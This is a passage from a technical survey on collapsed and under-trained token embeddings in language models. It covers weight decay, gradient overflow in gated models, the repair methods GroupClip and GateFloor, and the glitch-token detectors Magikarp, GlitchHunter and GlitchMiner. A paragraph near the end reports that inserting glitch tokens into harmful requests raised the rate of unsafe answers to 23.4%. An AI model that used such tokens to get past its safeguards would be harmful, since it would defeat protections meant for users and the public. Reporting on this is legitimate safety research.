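| BF16 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The coordinates of the row and of its normalized copy are well below half the gap in all three formats, so after the first attention layer the two tokens have the same hidden state, an average of the preceding text. Later positions also get the same result from either token, because the vectors they read from its position in the first layer are equally tiny. The model therefore makes the same predictions for both tokens, as if their rows were equal.

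This argument has a small gap in FP32. A coordinate of the attention output may be so close to zero that a trace of the row survives the addition. The next layer adds another vector of ordinary size, which almost always removes the trace.

Longer rows give a different result in each format. A row at the audit's threshold of 10⁻⁶ has normalized coordinates of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. These are large enough not to be lost to rounding in FP32, so two such tokens remain distinct. In BF16 they are less than half the gap between adjacent values, but the model usually sums the attention average at higher precision and rounds only the total. If the totals for two tokens lie on either side of a rounding boundary, they end up one step apart. This will probably happen in some of the 2,048 coordinates, so the two tokens are nearly but not exactly equivalent.

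Attention can make a token's hidden state much larger than its embedding row within one layer. Liu and colleagues measured a token in Falcon-H1-1.5B with a row of length 1.65 × 10⁻⁹. After the first layer, which includes attention, its hidden state had a length of 18.8. They didn't compare two near-zero tokens with each other.

If no start marker precedes the text, the first token, unlike later ones, can attend only to itself, so the layer adds no vector of ordinary size. The hidden state grows by a factor of up to about 300 per layer and reaches an ordinary size after roughly five layers. FP32 and BF16 have about the same relative precision for tiny numbers as for ordinary ones, so the directions of the two rows are preserved and the tokens remain distinct. In FP16, both rows would already be zero in the table. Liu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In transformers without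 a start marker or biases, the gradient at the first position grows as the row shrinks, in inverse proportion to its length, so small differences there have large effects.

Gated layers can also preserve the difference at later positions. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B has seven gated layers before its first attention layer. Liu and colleagues followed a token whose row had a length of 6.58 × 10⁻³⁶. The hidden state grew to 2.05 × 10⁻³² after the first layer and to 0.0085 just before attention, which raised it to 7.14. A length of 0.0085 is large enough to affect the result of attention even in 16-bit arithmetic. Two tokens with rows of length near 10⁻³⁶ can therefore remain distinct in this model, although much longer rows become equivalent in a standard transformer.

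### The shared push on output rows

The output row of an unused token receives a gradient at every step because the model assigns the token some probability and the token is never correct. Training lowers its score by pushing the row away from the model's hidden states. All unused tokens get nearly the same push, so their rows come to share a direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model may learn a constant component in its hidden states that gives all these tokens strongly negative scores.

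Adding the same vector to two rows can raise their cosine similarity, but it doesn't change the distance between them. Suppose two rows of length 1 are at right angles, and training adds to both a vector of length 3 that is at right angles to each. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9, but they are still √2 apart.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that it does shrink under certain conditions. Their lemma covers gradient descent with an added penalty on squared weights, which has the same effect here as weight decay. Let U[i] and U[j] be the output rows of two unused tokens, D = U[j] − U[i] their difference, and hₙ the final hidden state for training example n. Neither token is ever correct, so the gradient for row i is the average of pᵢhₙ over the examples, plus λU[i], where pᵢ is the token's probability for that example. Subtracting the update of one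 row from that of the other gives

D′ = (1 − ηλ) D − η · average of (pⱼ − pᵢ) hₙ

The two probabilities differ only because the scores differ, and the difference between the scores is hₙ · D. By the mean value theorem, pⱼ − pᵢ = pₙ (hₙ · D) for some number pₙ between pᵢ and pⱼ. If no hidden state is longer than r, and p is the highest probability that either token gets on any example, the length of the last term is at most ηr²p‖D‖. Hence

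‖D′‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) ‖D‖

The two rows get closer whenever r²p < λ. A normalization before the output table keeps r bounded, and p becomes small once the model learns not to predict unused tokens. For hidden states with 1,024 numbers, layer normalization with all gains at 1 gives r² = 1,024. With λ = 0.001, the rows then get closer whenever p is below about one in a million.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the last term of the equation can also bring the rows closer. For each example, that term subtracts ηpₙ(hₙ · D)hₙ from D, which reduces the part of D that points along hₙ. The token with the higher score gets a stronger push, so the scores move together. At ordinary learning rates, this happens even if λ is zero, though only in directions that the hidden states occupy.

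The experiments fit this reading. Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers with tied weights on logic problems, leaving 100 tokens out of the training data. They used AdamW, which the lemma doesn't cover. The unused tokens' rows became much more similar to one another in direction than the other tokens' rows did, especially with normalization before the output table. Stronger weight decay increased the effect, but the effect also occurred without weight decay. AdamW probably contributes, since it can turn tiny gradients into steps of normal size.

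### What convergence does to unfamiliar symbols

Lazić and colleagues tested whether a model can reason with symbols it has never seen. A typical problem gives the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, then asks whether B is true. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers yes or no. The researchers trained models with between 150 and 9,600 variable names, each a single token. They tested the models on 2,048 problems, replacing either the variable in the question or all variables with unused tokens.

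Standard models did well when all variables had familiar names but failed when even one was an unused token. In their reasoning, they omitted the unused token or replaced it with a familiar one. Adding an attention mechanism that copies input rows towards the output let the models solve problems with one unused token when the training data had enough variable names. They still failed when all variables were unused tokens, however many names the training data had.

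Lazić and colleagues attribute this failure at least partly to convergence, which leaves the model to tell several nearly identical rows apart. Freezing all embedding rows at their random starting values let every model handle unfamiliar symbols. Replacing the rows with new random values every 100 steps also worked, given enough variable names or the copying mechanism.

These interventions keep the rows apart and also prevent the model from learning, through the embeddings, never to produce the unused tokens. In one variant, the researchers stopped replacing the rows after 10,000 steps, and the cosine similarity of the unused rows rose to about 0.9. Models with the copying mechanism could still solve most versions of the task, so tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.9 can remain distinguishable. The researchers can't explain why freezing only the variable names worked less well than freezing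 all rows.

### Gemma 3's unused tokens

Google's Gemma 3 models have tied weights and 99 tokens that Google left unused for developers to assign meanings to later. Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table gives the mean cosine similarity within each group for the pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Unused, pretrained | Unused, instruction-tuned | Ordinary, pretrained | Ordinary, instruction-tuned |
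|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The similarity between unused rows is mostly lower in larger models. Lazić and colleagues note that larger models also have longer embedding rows, from 1,152 numbers in the 1B model to 5,376 in the 27B model, but the models differ in other ways too. Instruction tuning didn't make the unused rows more similar in any of the four models.

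None of these averages indicates a near-collision. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.79 are 0.65 apart. The previous section's exhaustive test of Gemma3-1B, whose vocabulary includes the 99 unused tokens, also found no two tokens with the same effect.

Instruction tuning may also make the vectors of rare tokens converge. In Gemma 3 1B, the cosine similarity between the vectors for an HTML closing tag and a string of punctuation from web code rose from −0.044 to 0.273. Such tokens may be rare in the instruction data, but that data isn't public.

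To test the effect on fine-tuning, Lazić and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned 1B model on their logic problems with 80 variable names. They used English adjectives, letters or Gemma's unused tokens as names, with four runs for each type. The runs with adjectives or letters reached about 90% accuracy in fewer than 500 steps, while the runs with unused tokens needed about 5,000.

The similar rows may explain the delay, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The model had already used letters and adjectives in many contexts, and it had learned to give unused tokens very low probabilities, which fine-tuning also has to reverse. A fairer comparison would first give the unused tokens new, well-separated rows without otherwise training them.

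### Rows stored as zero

Some unused rows appear to be exactly zero. In *Llama-3-8B-fixed-special-embedding*, the developer imone reports zero rows in the base version of Llama 3 8B for the three tokens that mark the end of a chat turn and the start and end of a header. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2024 talk by Daniel Han, whose company Unsloth makes fine-tuning software, the model's reserved tokens also have zero rows. A graph from the talk shows rows whose mean is zero.

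*Llama 3 8B GPTQ 8 Bit*, the page for a compressed copy of the model, describes a search of both embedding tables for tokens whose largest value is 0. Rows made up entirely of zeros are by far the most likely explanation for a match, because each row has 4,096 numbers and about half the numbers in an ordinary row are positive. A match isn't strict proof, since the other numbers in the row could be negative. *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds*, another repaired copy, describes the original rows as "randomly initialized" but reports no measurements. The evidence therefore favours exact zeros in the 8B base model.

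Ordinary weight decay doesn't explain the all-zero rows. It would need an accumulated decay of roughly 100 to turn a typical row into exact zeros in FP32, and it wouldn't normally zero the output rows, because they receive gradients from the softmax. Meta may have set the rows to zero or left their tokens out of the softmax during training.

These tokens have all-zero rows in both tables, so they collide exactly. If one of them is the entire input, with no start marker, the hidden state stays zero through every layer because Llama 3 has no bias terms. All output scores are then zero, so the model gives every token the same probability.

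Both Han and imone warn that these rows can cause invalid (NaN) gradients during fine-tuning. The cause isn't clear. Liu and colleagues shrank an input row of the related Llama-3.1-8B to a length of 10⁻³⁰ and still measured ordinary gradients of 56 to 98, provided the token wasn't at the start of the text.

### New rows set to an average

A common fix gives each untrained token the average of the trained rows, but this can create new collisions. In both tables, imone's published code assigns the same average to all three chat tokens. Their vectors stay equal until fine-tuning, which can separate them because the tokens occur in different places. Han recommends leaving untrained rows out of the average. This makes little difference in Llama 3, where including about 250 zero rows out of 128,256 would shorten the average by only 0.2%. *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds* avoids the shared average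 by copying these tokens' rows from the instruction-tuned model.

Developers who add tokens to a finished model often use more specific averages. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages. It set the row for each new token to the average of the rows for the pieces the old tokenizer would have split it into.

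New tokens with different pieces usually start with different rows, but averaging ignores the order of the pieces. If one new token consists of pieces a and b, and another of b and a, their starting rows are equal up to rounding. New tokens that share only some pieces also start with similar rows. If all old rows have the same length and are at right angles to each other, two new tokens that share one of their two pieces start with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Benki and colleagues then trained the new rows on about 3 billion tokens, which would separate such pairs if both tokens occurred often enough.

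The researchers wanted the old rows to stay fixed during this stage, so they set the gradients for those rows to zero. Weight decay still changed the rows by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The training loss looked normal, but scores on English tests fell almost to the level of guessing. The researchers solved the problem by saving the old rows before each step and restoring them afterwards. They made other changes during the same series of runs, so the decay may not account for the whole drop in English scores.

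### Lost updates in gated models

Near-zero input embeddings can disrupt the training of gated models. A gated layer multiplies its summary of earlier text by a factor computed from the current token, and in many designs this factor is zero when the input is zero. A token with a near-zero embedding therefore receives almost none of the summary, and its hidden state stays tiny for several layers. At each of these layers, RMSNorm divides the state by about √ε, which multiplies the gradients by up to 316 when ε is 10⁻⁵ and up to 1,000 when ε is 10⁻⁶.

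In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Liu and colleagues found that a near-zero token in the middle of a text produced a gradient entry of 2.1 × 10³⁵. They then set the first layer's gate to its value for the word "the" and left everything else unchanged, including how gradients flow through the gate. The entry fell to 6.71, so the blocked summary was the cause.

Such a gradient can cancel an entire training step. To keep steps from becoming too large, training software usually computes the total length G of all gradients and multiplies each of them by

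min(1, 1 / (G + 10⁻⁶))

Computing G requires squaring every entry. The largest FP32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the square of any entry above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ becomes infinite. This makes the multiplier zero, which erases every gradient from that batch. AdamW still moves most parameters using earlier gradients, so training continues without an error message. If a token with a near-zero row is occurring for the first time, its row has no earlier gradients, so it stays tiny and causes the same overflow when the token next occurs.

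In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 62 of the 131,072 tokens are reachable but have near-zero rows. When Liu and colleagues continued the model's training on Telugu text, these made up about one in 31,000 tokens. Each batch had 16,384 tokens, so 22.5% of batches contained at least one of them. The gradients of 19.8% of all batches were lost.

The damage was smaller in Falcon-H1-1.5B, whose layers combine attention with gated processing. Near-zero tokens occurred in 96.6% of batches of Mongolian text, but their gradients reached only a few million and never overflowed. They severely weakened the updates in about 12 of 1,000 steps.

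### Preventing and repairing the problem

Developers can exclude input embeddings from weight decay before pretraining, as the open model project Marin did for its 8-billion-parameter model. In an untied model, this keeps the unused input rows at their starting length but doesn't train them. The experiments with λ = 0 suggest that output rows would still converge. If a model already has near-zero rows, switching off the decay comes too late to prevent the first overflow.

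For such models, Liu and colleagues propose GroupClip, which limits the gradients of the input embeddings separately from those of the other parameters. It computes the length of the embedding gradient with 64-bit numbers, which don't overflow at these sizes. The other parameters keep their normal updates, and each near-zero row grows to a usable length after its token occurs. On Telugu, no batch lost its gradients, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.04 after 1,000 steps, versus 13.44 with the usual method. For Falcon-H1 on Mongolian text, final perplexity was 15.58 with GroupClip and 15.68 with the usual method, but this difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

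In a shorter Telugu test, replacing near-zero rows with the average row worked about as well as GroupClip. Perplexity after 300 steps was 15.96 with replacement, 15.95 with GroupClip and 16.57 with the usual method. But replacement changes the model's predictions even before further training. In Falcon3-7B, it raised the average loss on rare tokens from 3.8 to 9.8.

Changing the architecture can prevent the gradient problem even if some rows are tiny. GateFloor, also from Liu and colleagues, adds a small constant such as 0.1 to the gate, so a near-zero token still receives some information from earlier text. In a hybrid model with 370 million parameters, it reduced the gradient of a row of length 10⁻³⁰ at the first position from 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 0.13. Perplexity was 22.28 with GateFloor and 22.45 without it, in a single run of each.

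The methods that kept unused rows apart in the logic experiments are harder to apply to general models. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers on web text with frozen random embeddings, and these models predicted new text considerably worse than models with trainable embeddings.

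## How similarity measures find collapsed rows, and what surveys have found

Anyone with a model's weights can search its embedding tables for equal and nearly equal rows within minutes. The search needs more than one measure because weight decay shrinks unused input rows without changing their direction, while training turns unused output rows by pushing them all the same way, and they keep a nonzero length. Most published surveys look instead for glitch tokens, which make a model behave strangely, for example when a user asks it to repeat them. The surveys' counts for the same model can differ a hundredfold, mostly because they define failure differently.

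### Scanning a whole table

In Llama 3 8B, each of the two tables has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers. The quickest check finds exact duplicates by hashing the bytes of each row into a short fingerprint. Only rows with the same fingerprint can be equal, so one pass over the table is enough. Computers can store zero as +0 or −0, which have different bytes, so the scan should convert −0 to +0 before hashing.

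The next check is the length of each row. Computing it requires 64-bit arithmetic, because the square of a number near 10⁻³⁶ is too small for FP32 and becomes zero. Land and Bartolo plotted the lengths for many models and usually saw two peaks, one for ordinary tokens and a smaller one near zero.

Finding near-collisions in this table means comparing 128,256 × 128,255 / 2, or about 8.2 billion, pairs of rows. Each pair needs one dot product of 4,096 multiplications. A processor that performs 20 trillion operations a second would finish in about seven seconds, even if it computed every pair twice. Memory is a tighter limit than speed, because storing all the results in FP32 would take 66 GB. A program can instead compare 4,096 rows at a time with the whole table, which takes 32 blocks of 2.1 GB each, and keep only each row's closest neighbours.

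The same dot products, combined with the row lengths, give both the cosine similarity and the distance. Computing the distance this way loses precision when two rows are close, because it subtracts nearly equal numbers. For rows of length 1, an FP32 error of about 10⁻⁷ in the squared distance hides any distance below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The program should therefore recompute the distance for the closest pairs directly from the differences between their coordinates.

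Closeness in the table doesn't show whether the model can tell two tokens apart, so the last step is to swap them. The tester runs the same prompts with one token and then the other, and compares the next-token probabilities. Entering token IDs directly prevents the tokenizer from splitting the text differently. The token should be in the middle of the prompt, because a tiny row can have a different effect at the start. Running an unchanged prompt several times, alone and in batches, shows how much rounding affects the output. For 1,000 candidate pairs and 20 prompts, the test takes 40,000 runs.

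To test the output rows of an untied model, the tester has to compare the two tokens' scores after many different prompts, because swapping input tokens tests only the input rows.

### What to expect from random rows

A high cosine similarity means little without a baseline, such as the similarity we would expect if all 128,256 rows pointed in random directions. To estimate it, take two rows and scale each to length 1. Rotating the axes doesn't change the angle between them, so we can place one row along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then the other row's first coordinate. The squares of that row's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/4,096 on average, and a typical cosine similarity is about 1/64, or 0.016, in magnitude.

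The largest of 8.2 billion values is much higher. In d dimensions, the probability that two random directions have a cosine similarity above c is at most e^(−dc²/2). Among N pairs, the expected number above c is therefore at most N · e^(−dc²/2). This equals 1 when

c = √(2 ln N / d) = √(2 × 22.8 / 4,096) ≈ 0.106

The bound is slightly loose. A more exact calculation gives a typical maximum of about 0.10, and the chance that any pair exceeds 0.11 is below 1%. The baseline is higher for shorter rows. For GPT-2, with 1.26 billion pairs and 768 numbers per row, the same formula gives 0.23.

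Trained rows have similarities far above this baseline without being duplicates. Tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar updates, so their rows come to point in similar directions. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is 32 times the typical random value and practically impossible by chance, yet two rows of equal length with that similarity are a full row length apart. At 0.99, they are still 14% of a row length apart.

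*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) gives an extreme example from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The 20 tokens with the highest scores along one of the main directions of the model's embedding table have a mean cosine similarity of 0.88. Most are different English words and word fragments in an old spelling that uses the long s (ſ). Two rows of equal length with this similarity would be about half their length apart.

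### What cosine and distance miss

Cosine similarity does not detect rows that weight decay has shrunk. The 250 unused rows in OLMoE-1B-7B are only about 5 × 10⁻¹² apart, but the cosine similarity between two of them is probably near zero, as it is for any unrelated pair. Checking lengths or distances finds them immediately.

A component that most rows share causes the opposite problem. *Mapping the semantic void*, an essay on the open model GPT-J, reports that the model's input rows have lengths of about 2 and that their average has a length of 1.718. *Mapping the semantic void* also puts most rows at a distance of about 1 from this average. If the parts of two rows that remain after subtracting the average are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the full rows is

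1.718² / (1.718² + 1²) ≈ 0.75

The random baseline for a table of this width is about 0.10, so almost every pair in GPT-J looks very similar by comparison. The usual correction is centring, which subtracts the average row from every row and leaves the distances between rows unchanged.

Centring can also hide a collapse. About 1,000 of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens lie unusually close to the average, some within 0.06 of it. Any two rows within 0.06 of the average are at most 0.12 apart, while ordinary rows are typically about 1.4 apart. After centring, these close rows become short vectors that may point in unrelated directions, so their cosine similarity can be low. The examples below are calculated using GPT-J's average. They assume that the rows in each pair are at right angles after the average is subtracted, except for the shrunken pair, whose rows are at right angles before it is subtracted.

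| Pair of rows | Length of each | Distance | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary rows | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two rows near the average | 1.7 | 0.08 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Two rows shrunk by decay | 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0 | 1 |

The distance between two rows distinguishes both kinds of collapse from an ordinary pair. Plain cosine similarity misses rows that have shrunk to nearly zero. Centred cosine similarity detects them, because subtracting the average from two nearly zero vectors leaves almost the same vector, but it misses rows near the average.

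Distance also has weaknesses. Very short rows dominate lists of nearest neighbours, so anyone using such a list should also check row lengths. Distance misses pairs that differ only in length, and it may not single out unused output rows, which can point in the same direction but be far apart.

Many of GPT-J's glitch tokens are among the rows near the average. Their distances from it don't fit the consensus, reported in the essay, that these rows had hardly moved from their random starting positions. If the starting rows were random and centred on zero, an unmoved row would be at least about 1.7 from the trained average, not 0.06. Something must have moved these rows along with the others, or the starting rows already shared a direction.

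### Where the common direction comes from

Land and Bartolo noticed that all rows in Google's Gemma models are very similar to one another. They attribute this to training that pushes all embeddings in the same direction, an explanation from a 2021 paper by Daniel Biś and colleagues. They also point out that a component shared by all output rows has no effect on predictions, because it adds the same number to every score. The training loss therefore does not remove this component once it exists.

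The explanation is incomplete for an output table under plain gradient descent. If the final hidden state is h, the gradient for the output row of token i is

(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where pᵢ is the token's probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The probabilities sum to 1, and so do the yᵢ, so the gradients of all rows sum to zero. The many small pushes on the wrong tokens exactly balance the large opposite push on the correct one. Plain gradient descent can change individual rows, but their average stays where it started.

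Adam breaks this balance because it can turn a rare token's tiny gradients into steps nearly as large as those of a common token. The steps then no longer sum to zero, so the average can drift. In a tied model, the shared rows also get gradients from their use as inputs, and these need not sum to zero either. The softmax argument doesn't apply to GPT-J's untied input table, so its common direction must come from the gradients that reach the inputs or from the starting values.

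Miyashita recently measured how strong the leading direction is in three models. He used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the output table, in decreasing order of the sum of all rows' squared components along each direction. The first direction has the largest sum, so it nearly coincides with the common direction if the common direction is strong. The first sum is 35 times the second in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 15 times in Gemma-2-2B, but only 3.6 times in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A large language model therefore need not have a dominant common direction.

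Miyashita attributes the differences mainly to training data. He also speculates, without evidence, that Google may have deliberately trained Gemma to concentrate its rows along a few directions. The gradient argument suggests that the optimizer and tied weights could have a similar effect with any data. The three models differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different optimizers, and with tied and untied tables.

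### Land and Bartolo's search for under-trained tokens

In 2024, Land and Bartolo published a method that Wu and colleagues and others call Magikarp. It ranks tokens by an indicator computed from the weights, then tests the most suspicious ones in prompts. It leaves out unreachable tokens and those that contain only part of a character, because neither kind can appear in an ordinary text prompt.

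For untied models, the indicator is the length of the input row, and the shortest rows are the most suspicious. For tied models, the method needs a few tokens that are known to be unused, such as bytes that never occur in valid text. It averages their output rows to get a reference vector u and gives each token the score

1 − cos(U[i], u)

A low score means that the row points in nearly the same direction as those of unused tokens.

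The length indicator depends on how the developers applied weight decay. OLMo v1 used no weight decay, so unused input rows didn't shrink, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, decay affects only weights that the model uses in a given step, so unused rows keep a low but clearly nonzero length, which still identifies them.

The method then tests the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores. One prompt shows a device that has repeated the token many times, another asks what the token means, and a third just repeats the token. The model generates three tokens after each prompt. A candidate counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% at all of these positions.

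OLMo v1.7 7B allowed a fuller check because its training data is public. All the indicators correlated strongly with the number of times a token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in prompts and found 191 that met the 1% criterion. The 993 most suspicious tokens included 175 of these, so testing only that 2% of the eligible tokens would have found 92% of those that met the criterion. But the other 818 suspicious tokens didn't meet it, so a short row alone doesn't mean that the model can't reproduce the token.

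The table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Weights | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | untied | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | untied | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | untied | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | untied | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | untied | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 5,117 | 800 |

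Confirmed under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The main cause appears to be a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. Pythia's tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, and very few of its tokens are under-trained. A single document can be enough to create a token. In the code model StarCoder2, tokens that are fragments of Swiss German dialect names come from one file of word-game solutions.

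The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the candidates meet the criterion and many tokens just outside the top 2% probably would too. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary size, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens, so the count depends on the model as well as the tokenizer.

Because of the common direction in Gemma, Land and Bartolo tested whether correcting for it improves the ranking. They either centred the output rows or removed their first principal component, the direction along which the centred rows vary most. The table gives the number of confirmed tokens among the top 2% for each version.

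| Model | Cosine | Cosine after centring | Cosine without first component | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 |
| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 797 | 800 |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Neither correction helps consistently. Centring finds 5% more tokens in Gemma 2B but 14% fewer in Mistral 7B. This is probably because the method only needs a ranking, and a shared component raises all cosine similarities to the reference vector but changes their order much less. A search for near-collisions with a fixed cosine threshold depends on the values themselves, so it still needs the correction.

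Miyashita's cluster of old spellings in Gemma-2-2B may reflect under-training, although he concludes that historical books had a dominant influence on the model's training. Land and Bartolo found tokens with the long s among the under-trained tokens in the first Gemma models, and rare tokens whose output rows have converged would form the same kind of tight cluster. The sign of a direction in Miyashita's method is also arbitrary, so the highest-scoring tokens can have either the most or the least of the component.

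### Searching by clusters and by uncertainty

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents GlitchHunter, a tool based on the observation that glitch tokens lie close together. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding table, giving closer neighbours heavier links. The Leiden algorithm then divides this network into densely linked groups. GlitchHunter tests 5% of the tokens in each group, drops groups with too few failures, and repeats the process with the remaining tokens until nothing changes. The published threshold is a failure rate of at least 0, which would keep every group, so the program presumably requires at least one failure.

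The best evidence for clustering comes from a simpler method that Li and colleagues used for comparison. They divided each table into 50 clusters and took the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space. On average, 30% of the tokens in that cluster were glitch tokens, compared with 3% of randomly chosen tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the figures were 22% and 0.5%. This fits the pattern in GPT-J, where many glitch tokens are close to the average row.

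In tests on eight models, GlitchHunter found 63% of the known glitch tokens, and more than 99% of the tokens it flagged were in fact glitch tokens. Its reported running times averaged 83 minutes, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token.

GlitchMiner takes a different approach. Its developers, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t, supply the beginning of the answer, and compute the entropy of the probabilities for the next token:

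H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The entropy is low if one token gets nearly all the probability and high if many tokens share it. Glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones in every model tested.

Computing the entropy for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from a token t₀ with row e₀ and uses the gradient of the entropy to estimate the value for each of the 32 nearest neighbours:

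H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e − e₀)

where e is the neighbour's row. It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it in this prompt and in two others taken from GlitchHunter and Magikarp.

GlitchMiner therefore doesn't assume that glitch tokens have short rows or any other pattern, but it does use the embedding table to decide where to look next. By default it starts from the shortest row, although random starts worked about as well. Larger neighbourhoods generally made it less effective. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the estimate being less accurate for distant rows. Clustering could also contribute, because if glitch tokens cluster, the nearest neighbours of one would often be glitch tokens too.

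Searching for high entropy can miss one kind of near-collision. If a rare token's row nearly equals a familiar token's, the model may confidently output the familiar token when asked to repeat the rare one. The answer is wrong but the entropy is low, so GlitchMiner would probably test the rare token late or never.

Wu and colleagues compared the three tools by counting how many of the first 2,000 tokens each tool proposed were glitch tokens. The averages in the last row cover ten models.

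| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 35 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Average | 93 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's average lead over Magikarp is about 11%, partly because of models such as Llama 2, where row length is a weaker guide. For Llama 3.1, Magikarp found more tokens in its first 1,000 proposals, 664 against GlitchMiner's 568. Wu and colleagues report only how many tokens each tool found, so it is unclear how much the two sets overlap.

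GlitchHunter's developers, Li and colleagues, reported about 1,494 correct detections and no false alarms for Llama-2-7B-chat, while Wu and colleagues counted only 126 correct detections. Different definitions of a glitch token probably explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length, whereas Wu and colleagues count it only if the model fails three repetition prompts. GlitchHunter also doesn't rank the tokens it returns, which puts it at a disadvantage when only the first 2,000 count.

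### How models behave on glitch tokens

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave a suitable answer about the game studio Nitrome when a space separated "The" from the name. Without the space, "TheNitrome" is a single token, and the model talked about curry dishes. Li and colleagues examined a total of 7,895 such glitch tokens across seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

When asked to repeat a glitch token, the models most often produced random characters, which made up 80% of the failures in GPT-3.5-turbo and 30% in Llama2-7b-chat. In other cases they repeated the question, gave an unrelated word or made a small spelling mistake, as when Llama2-13b-chat turned the German "wurden" into "werden". Without a length limit, answers to prompts with glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

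Some failures look like the effects of a near-collision. Land and Bartolo asked several commercial models to copy a list of strings containing under-trained tokens, one string per line. In one reply, a model described the second and third strings as identical to the first, although all three were different. OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 also wrote wrong strings and then failed to tell them from the originals. The weights of these models aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the tokens' embedding rows are close.

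*Mapping the semantic void* reports that GPT-J, when asked to define a new vector placed at the average of its rows, answered "a person who is not a member of a group". GPT-3 gave nearly the same definition for several different glitch tokens, including " guiActiveUn" and a fragment of Japanese. A plausible explanation is that these tokens' rows are close to the average of GPT-3's table, but similar answers to one prompt don't prove that the tokens are interchangeable.

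Glitch tokens also occur in current models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. In one example, a model given "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but given the single token "fortawesome", it describes a game about building forts. They also added glitch tokens to 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. After the researchers replaced each glitch token with other tokens for the same text, the share fell to 6.1%. For commercial models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, they cite only user reports from online forums.

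### How far the surveys agree

The surveys overlap in two small models with similar vocabularies, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Some surveys used the base model and others a chat or instruction-tuned version. The figures for GlitchHunter are the totals implied by its reported recall.

| Survey | A token counts if the model | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magikarp, 2024 | gives it a probability below 1% in three repetitive prompts | 20 | 53 |
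| GlitchMiner, 2024 | fails to repeat it in three prompts | at least 532 | at least 302 |
| GlitchHunter, 2024 | fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | about 2,300 | about 1,020 |
| GlitchPatch, 2026 | fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | not tested | 6,240 |

GlitchHunter and GlitchPatch use the same three tasks, but GlitchPatch's count for Mistral 7B is six times GlitchHunter's. Li and colleagues showed the model three solved examples before each question, while Tang and colleagues list one-line instructions such as "Repeat the string". The prompts may therefore affect the count as much as the tokens do, although the surveys may also have used different versions of the model.

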